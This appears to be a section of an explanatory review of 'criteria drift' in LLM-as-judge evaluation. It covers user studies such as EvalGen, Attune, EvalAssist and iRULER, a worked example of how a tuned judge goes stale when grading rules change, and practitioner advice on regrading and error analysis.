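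Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune, each on a single task for 35 to 40 minutes. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. One teaching assistant added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays where these seemed to matter. Participants rarely went back to the criteria after this initial check, which Chopra and colleagues call "a one-time activity". They spent most of the remaining time changing how the criteria affected the scores. For example, one participant asked the system to give more weight to persuasive reasoning and less to the number of relevant examples.

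So the list of criteria settled while the scoring kept changing. In Attune, a change from "all" to "most" could appear as a new scoring rule and leave the list unchanged, which matters when comparing the two studies. Attune's users also could not edit a criterion's definition. Several tried to get around this by deleting criteria and adding them again with new definitions, which suggests that they were reinterpreting some criteria.

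The conditions also made it easier to settle on criteria early. Attune derived its criteria from the texts, so participants started with a list that already reflected the material. They trusted it quickly, and when some added a criterion that matched none of the texts, they took this to mean the list was complete. In an earlier study by the same team, twelve people used a prototype that did not derive any criteria for them. They discovered criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The two groups used different tools and did partly different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

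Attune's users also worked with a fixed set of texts, so the study does not test what happens when new ones keep arriving. Most users were scoring essays, patient notes or leases, not the outputs of a model they were trying to improve, so they had no reason to relax their standards to suit a model. Chopra and colleagues suggest longer studies to see how scoring rules change as experts meet new kinds of data. The best evidence of stability over a longer period comes from the Duke study of research ideas, where the weighting of criteria stayed steady, but the experimenters had supplied those criteria.

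Shankar and colleagues end their argument by asking whether aligning an evaluator with its user is "an actualizable goal", since the usual methods assume that a set of correct labels already exists. If only the weak claim is true, the goal makes sense, because the user has a standard and more grading should bring the assertions closer to it. If the strong claim is true, grading can itself change what the user wants. The assertions could still be measured against the user's current criteria if the user regraded the earlier outputs, but a good result might not last. P9 asked whether maintaining the assertions over time would mean running the entire process again. If the strong claim is true, it could, whenever the outputs change in a way that P9 has not seen before.

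## What follows for LLM judges, and how the idea was taken up

P9's question about maintaining assertions matters to anyone who tunes an LLM judge to human grades. Tuning fits the judge to the criteria the person held while grading. If those criteria later change, the judge keeps applying the old ones, and users can't tell from its verdicts that the criteria are outdated.

### How a judge goes stale

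In an invented example, a developer grades ten outputs from a pipeline like the one in the EvalGen study, under the rule that all extracted entities must be proper nouns. Four outputs break the rule, and an LLM judge fails exactly those four. Its alignment score, which combines coverage and the false failure rate, is 100%.

The developer then decides that only most of the entities need to be proper nouns. Three of the four bad outputs now count as good, but the judge has not changed, so it still fails all four.

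| | Under "all" | Under "most" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 4 | 1 |
| Good outputs | 6 | 9 |
| Outputs the judge fails | 4 | 4 |
| Coverage | 4/4 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| False failure rate | 0/6 = 0 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Alignment score | 100% | 80% |

The developer will only discover the drop by regrading, because the judge still scores 100% against the old grades. Holding back some graded outputs as a final test shows whether the judge works on examples that did not influence its prompt, but a stale judge will still pass if the developer graded those by the old rule too.

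The developer also can't tell from the 80% what went wrong. Suppose the developer had kept "all" and added a new criterion that two of the six good outputs break. There would be six bad outputs, and the judge would catch four of them without failing any good ones. Coverage would be 0.67 and the false failure rate 0, which again gives 80%. But this judge is too lenient, while the one in the table is too strict, so developers should look at coverage and the false failure rate separately.

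A Python function that checked the "all" rule perfectly would become outdated in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to LLMs. Shankar and colleagues became less harsh about LLM judges between versions of their paper. In the preprint's introduction, they wrote that LLMs that perform evaluations "cannot be trusted". In the published introduction, they wrote that they "can be effective", but that it is still hard to make either LLM judges or code match what users want. In both abstracts, they warn that LLM-written evaluators inherit all the problems of the LLMs they evaluate. The published wording fits criteria drift better, because even a perfectly trustworthy judge would be wrong once the person's criteria had changed.

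### Regrading and its cost

Shankar and colleagues propose that tools let people refine their criteria while grading outputs, whereas EvalGen made them finish one round before starting another. A tool might also adjust the criteria automatically as the user grades and comments. They suggest letting people grade outputs on each criterion separately and putting examples of good and bad outputs in the judge's prompt. They also advise regrading outputs or rethinking the criteria whenever the outputs change, whether because of a new model version, an edited prompt or a change to an earlier step in a chain of prompts.

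The EvalGen team had avoided separate grades for each criterion because they take longer, but they make later changes easier. If each output has only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a developer who relaxes the proper-noun rule has to reread every bad output to find those that failed because of it. With separate grades, the developer could find them immediately. Either way, the developer can skip the good outputs, because relaxing a rule can't make a good output bad. After adding a criterion, the developer has to recheck only the good outputs, since a new requirement can't make a bad output good.

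Some participants wanted to treat criteria separately for other reasons. P8 thought grading for just one criterion might be more efficient. P3 wanted to set a different permitted false failure rate for each criterion, because some "must absolutely pass" and others matter less.

Regrading can still be a lot of work. Hamel Husain, who advises companies on evaluation, teaches a course on the subject with Shankar. In *AI Evals*, a list of answers to their students' questions on hamel.dev, they recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure an LLM judge should detect. A team with five judges would therefore have 500 to 1,000 labels to keep up to date. Husain and Shankar also expect an LLM judge to need weekly maintenance, so they reserve judges for failures that persist after the team has fixed the prompt. They note that many apparent failures occur because nobody told the model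 about a preference, such as wanting short answers.

They also recommend a separate judge for each type of failure, which means grading each criterion separately. If a team changes its rubric to settle a disagreement, they say the team should relabel the affected examples. Relabeling would also fix the stale judge in the invented example.

### Settled labels and fixed benchmarks

Methods for calibrating LLM judges usually take the human labels as given. Shankar and colleagues single out AutoCalibrate, a 2023 method that needs a large set of expert-labelled outputs and criteria settled in advance. They object that developers' criteria keep changing in practice. If the experts' criteria drift while they label, the method will be fitting the judge to several standards at once.

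The difficulty remains when an LLM works out the criteria. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) infer a rubric from comments that reviewers have left on passages of text. An LLM uses the rubric to predict comments on other passages, and another step revises the rubric where the predictions are wrong. Across nine tasks, an LLM judge gave the predicted comments an average of 4.93 out of 10 for matching the reference comments, compared with 2.90 without a rubric. This answers part of the objection, because nobody has to write criteria in advance. But the reference comments stay fixed, so if a reviewer had relaxed a rule halfway through writing them, the method would still try to fit a single rubric to both the earlier and later comments.

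Stale criteria can do more damage when software uses them to rewrite prompts. An automatic prompt optimiser tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. With the stale judge from the invented example, the optimiser would favour prompts that produce only proper nouns, and the outputs might get worse in ways the developer now cares about more.

Shankar and colleagues also criticize benchmarks, which are built on the assumption that criteria are well defined and data well labelled. That assumption is reasonable when answers are objectively right or wrong. For matters of taste, a benchmark can measure outputs accurately against its own criteria and still be a poor guide to what a particular developer wants.

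Comparing systems, however, requires fixed criteria. In the invented example, six of the ten outputs pass under "all" and nine pass under "most". A developer who tested one model in January under the first rule and another in March under the second would see the pass rate rise from 60% to 90%, even if the two models had written identical outputs. To compare them fairly, the developer has to grade both sets of outputs with the same version of the criteria.

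Developers can do this and still let their criteria change, as long as they record which version of the criteria each grade used and keep the old outputs so they can rescore them under the new version. Husain and Shankar instead accept on hamel.dev that scores may stop being comparable as the test set changes, and suggest tracking long-term progress with product measures such as active users or the share of customers who leave. These measures don't depend on anyone's grading criteria, but prices, competitors and many other things besides output quality also affect them.

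### Commercial tools

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM applications, took up the paper within months. In *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*, Chase (2024) announced a feature in LangSmith, the company's testing product, that stores users' corrections to a judge's verdicts and includes them as examples in the judge's prompt in later runs. Chase says the paper "helped motivate" this use of feedback, although the paper proposed a different solution. The announcement doesn't mention criteria drift, and LangChain drew instead on the paper's wider aim of matching judges to people's preferences.

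The feature also resembles what EvalGen's users had asked for. That same month, Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, quoted Shankar as saying that people in the study expected and wanted the LLM to learn from any interaction, ideally after one or two demonstrations.

Learning from corrections can help a judge keep up with changing criteria, because the newest corrections reflect the newest criteria. But the old corrections become misleading. After a criterion changes from "all" to "most", the prompt could contain one output that failed for including a common noun and a similar one that passed. Someone would have to remove or update the earlier example. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* also found that judges accept too many outputs when most of their sample verdicts are acceptances.

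A year later, LangChain released a feature that has users choose their criteria before they grade outputs, an order that criteria drift calls into question. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) credits an article by Eugene Yan, a machine-learning engineer, and does not mention Shankar and colleagues. Users collect representative outputs, grade them to create a "golden set", and adjust the judge's prompt until its scores match their own. LangSmith saves an earlier alignment score so that users can see whether a new prompt does better. That comparison is useful while the golden set stays fixed, but a user who changes a criterion has to regrade the set and calculate a new baseline.

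Yan's own tool is closer to the paper. In *AlignEval*, Yan quotes the paper's claim that nobody can completely determine criteria before judging outputs, but doesn't use the term "criteria drift". The app, released in October 2024, requires users to label 20 outputs as pass or fail before they can write any criteria, whereas EvalGen let users choose whether to grade first. Yan recommends labelling 50 to 100.

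According to Yan, teams that write criteria without looking at outputs either measure things that rarely go wrong, such as spelling, or demand what the technology can't yet do, such as autonomous agents in 2023. Yan therefore wants people to "calibrate human criteria to AI output" as well as AI output to human criteria. This helps teams avoid pointless tests, but it also encourages them to lower their standards to suit the model. Autonomous agents are now in everyday use, so a team that dropped that demand in 2023 should have restored it since. Keeping a list of the criteria it relaxed would let a team test them again with each new model.

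### How practitioners teach it

Husain and Shankar use the term "criteria drift" in their teaching. On hamel.dev, they advise against writing a detailed rubric before reviewing examples, because reviewers busy checking each item overlook problems that aren't on the list. Their example is a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might have to read several conversations before realising that this frustrates customers.

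Husain and Shankar recommend starting with error analysis. A reviewer reads complete records of users' sessions and writes free-form notes on anything that seems wrong, then sorts the notes into types of failure and counts them. They borrowed this method from qualitative research, and the EvalGen team analysed its own interview transcripts in essentially the same way. The reviewer should annotate at least 30 records before an AI agent suggests any failures, since the agent's guesses could bias the reviewer's judgment. After that, the agent can search for similar cases while the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

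Reviewers should continue until further records reveal no new types of failure and don't change the existing ones, a point that qualitative researchers call "theoretical saturation". Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 records. In an earlier guide on hamel.dev, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain similarly recommends starting with about 30 examples and continuing until nothing new turns up.

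These numbers come from experience, not an experiment, but the stopping rule is sensible. A reviewer who has seen every type of failure but is still undecided between "all" and "most" isn't finished. The rule also assumes that criteria can settle for a while, which fits the weak claim that any list written in advance will be incomplete. Husain and Shankar do not expect criteria to stay settled, and they recommend repeating the analysis after significant changes, such as a new model or prompt, aiming to review at least 100 fresh records each time. The review cycles they have seen typically last two to four weeks. They argue in hamel.dev's *Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (2025) that even if a model were perfect, people would need to observe its behaviour to work out their requirements.

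Husain also objects to letting an agent choose what to test. In a post on hamel.dev about having Claude write evaluations, he describes how Claude recommended an evaluator for call transfers before anyone had looked at the data. He asks how users were supposed to know at that point whether the evaluator was worth building.

Practitioners disagree about how many criteria to set in advance. Yan, in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, recommends "eval-driven development", which means defining success criteria before building a feature. Asked whether teams should work this way, Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no", because nobody can predict all the ways an LLM will fail. They make an exception for specific rules such as never mentioning competitors. The two positions are closer than they sound if a team treats its early criteria as provisional, starting with the rules it already knows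 and adding others after reading outputs.

Husain and Shankar also advise most companies to let one expert make the final decisions about quality. This avoids disagreements between graders but doesn't stop that expert's own criteria from changing. In the hamel.dev guide, Husain describes building a judge for Honeycomb, a software company whose product turned plain-English questions into database queries. Phillip Carter, the company's expert, graded queries and wrote critiques, and Husain revised the judge's prompt to match. After three rounds, the judge agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. But Carter had also been reading the judge's reasoning, and said it revealed that "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases".

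Some of that agreement may therefore have come from Carter coming to agree with the judge. If the judge helped Carter apply a standard more consistently, that was an improvement. But an expert could also adopt a judge's mistake this way, and the agreement rate would rise in both cases. Asking experts to grade some outputs before they see the judge's verdict would help to distinguish the two cases.

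### Research tools that cite criteria drift

Two later papers cite criteria drift and present tools built around revising criteria. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM. Each completed six tasks, writing criteria for an LLM judge to apply to article summaries, answers from a human-resources chatbot and emails about an office party. The judge assessed outputs one at a time in half the tasks and compared them in pairs in the other half. Participants could revise their criteria and rerun the judge until they were satisfied, and they ran 131 evaluations in total.

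When the judge assessed outputs one at a time, the most common changes were making a criterion more specific (37%) and switching to a different judge model (18%). One participant first asked for an inclusive email that mentioned several cultures' holidays, then added that it should use terms like "holiday" and "festive". Others made their criteria more general. Participants also interpreted the task differently. One took inclusiveness to mean affordability and wanted gift exchanges limited to $40.

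These revisions show that people rarely stick with their first wording, but not every revision is criteria drift. Someone who adds "festive" may have changed their mind about what makes an email inclusive, or may only be explaining the same idea more clearly to the judge. Participants could also revise their own verdicts. One said the judge was "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric", much as Carter had learned from the judge at Honeycomb.

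EvalAssist lets users refine their criteria on a small set of outputs, then export them and apply them unchanged to the full dataset. The criteria may fit the small set too closely, so Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users a variety of tasks while they are still refining the criteria.

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to writing. Their tool scores a text against a rubric, explains why it earned one level and not another, and suggests edits that would raise the score. It can also use a "rubric-of-rubrics" to check whether the user's criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the language is clear. The team compared iRULER with two simpler systems, one that gave only an overall score and a general comment, and one that showed rubric scores without explaining them.

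In the first experiment, 48 people revised essays. Their essays improved by an average of 30.8 points out of 100 with iRULER, 23.8 with the unexplained rubric and 16.2 with general comments, as scored by an LLM using a rubric. iRULER's advantage over the unexplained rubric was statistically significant on only one of the team's two LLM scoring methods. In the second, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch, and the average scores were 86.3, 79.7 and 78.4 respectively. Two experienced writing tutors graded a sample of the essays, and their total scores agreed closely with those of the rubric-based judge.

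Neither experiment tested criteria drift directly. To compare the systems in the essay experiment, Bai and colleagues had to score every essay against the same rubric, as a benchmark does, and participants could not change it.

A third, much smaller study was the only one that let people revise a rubric while using it. Six participants wrote their own rubrics, applied them to texts and went back to make changes, averaging 1.9 rounds of revision before they were satisfied. Scores rose by 7.5 points for the rubrics and 10.5 for the texts, but the study had no comparison group, and participants changed the rubrics and texts together. One participant noticed that the tool was correcting grammar under "organization" and narrowed that criterion to structure. Like some of the changes in EvalAssist, this edit may have clarified the instruction to the judge without changing the participant's standard.

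Revising the rubric and the text together was also tiring. One of the six said that asking whether the rubric and the essay were both well written "felt like my brain was splitting in two", and another found it a burden to keep switching between the roles of teacher and editor. A tool that lets users refine criteria while they grade avoids EvalGen's separate rounds, but it can be hard to use because users have to handle both jobs at once.
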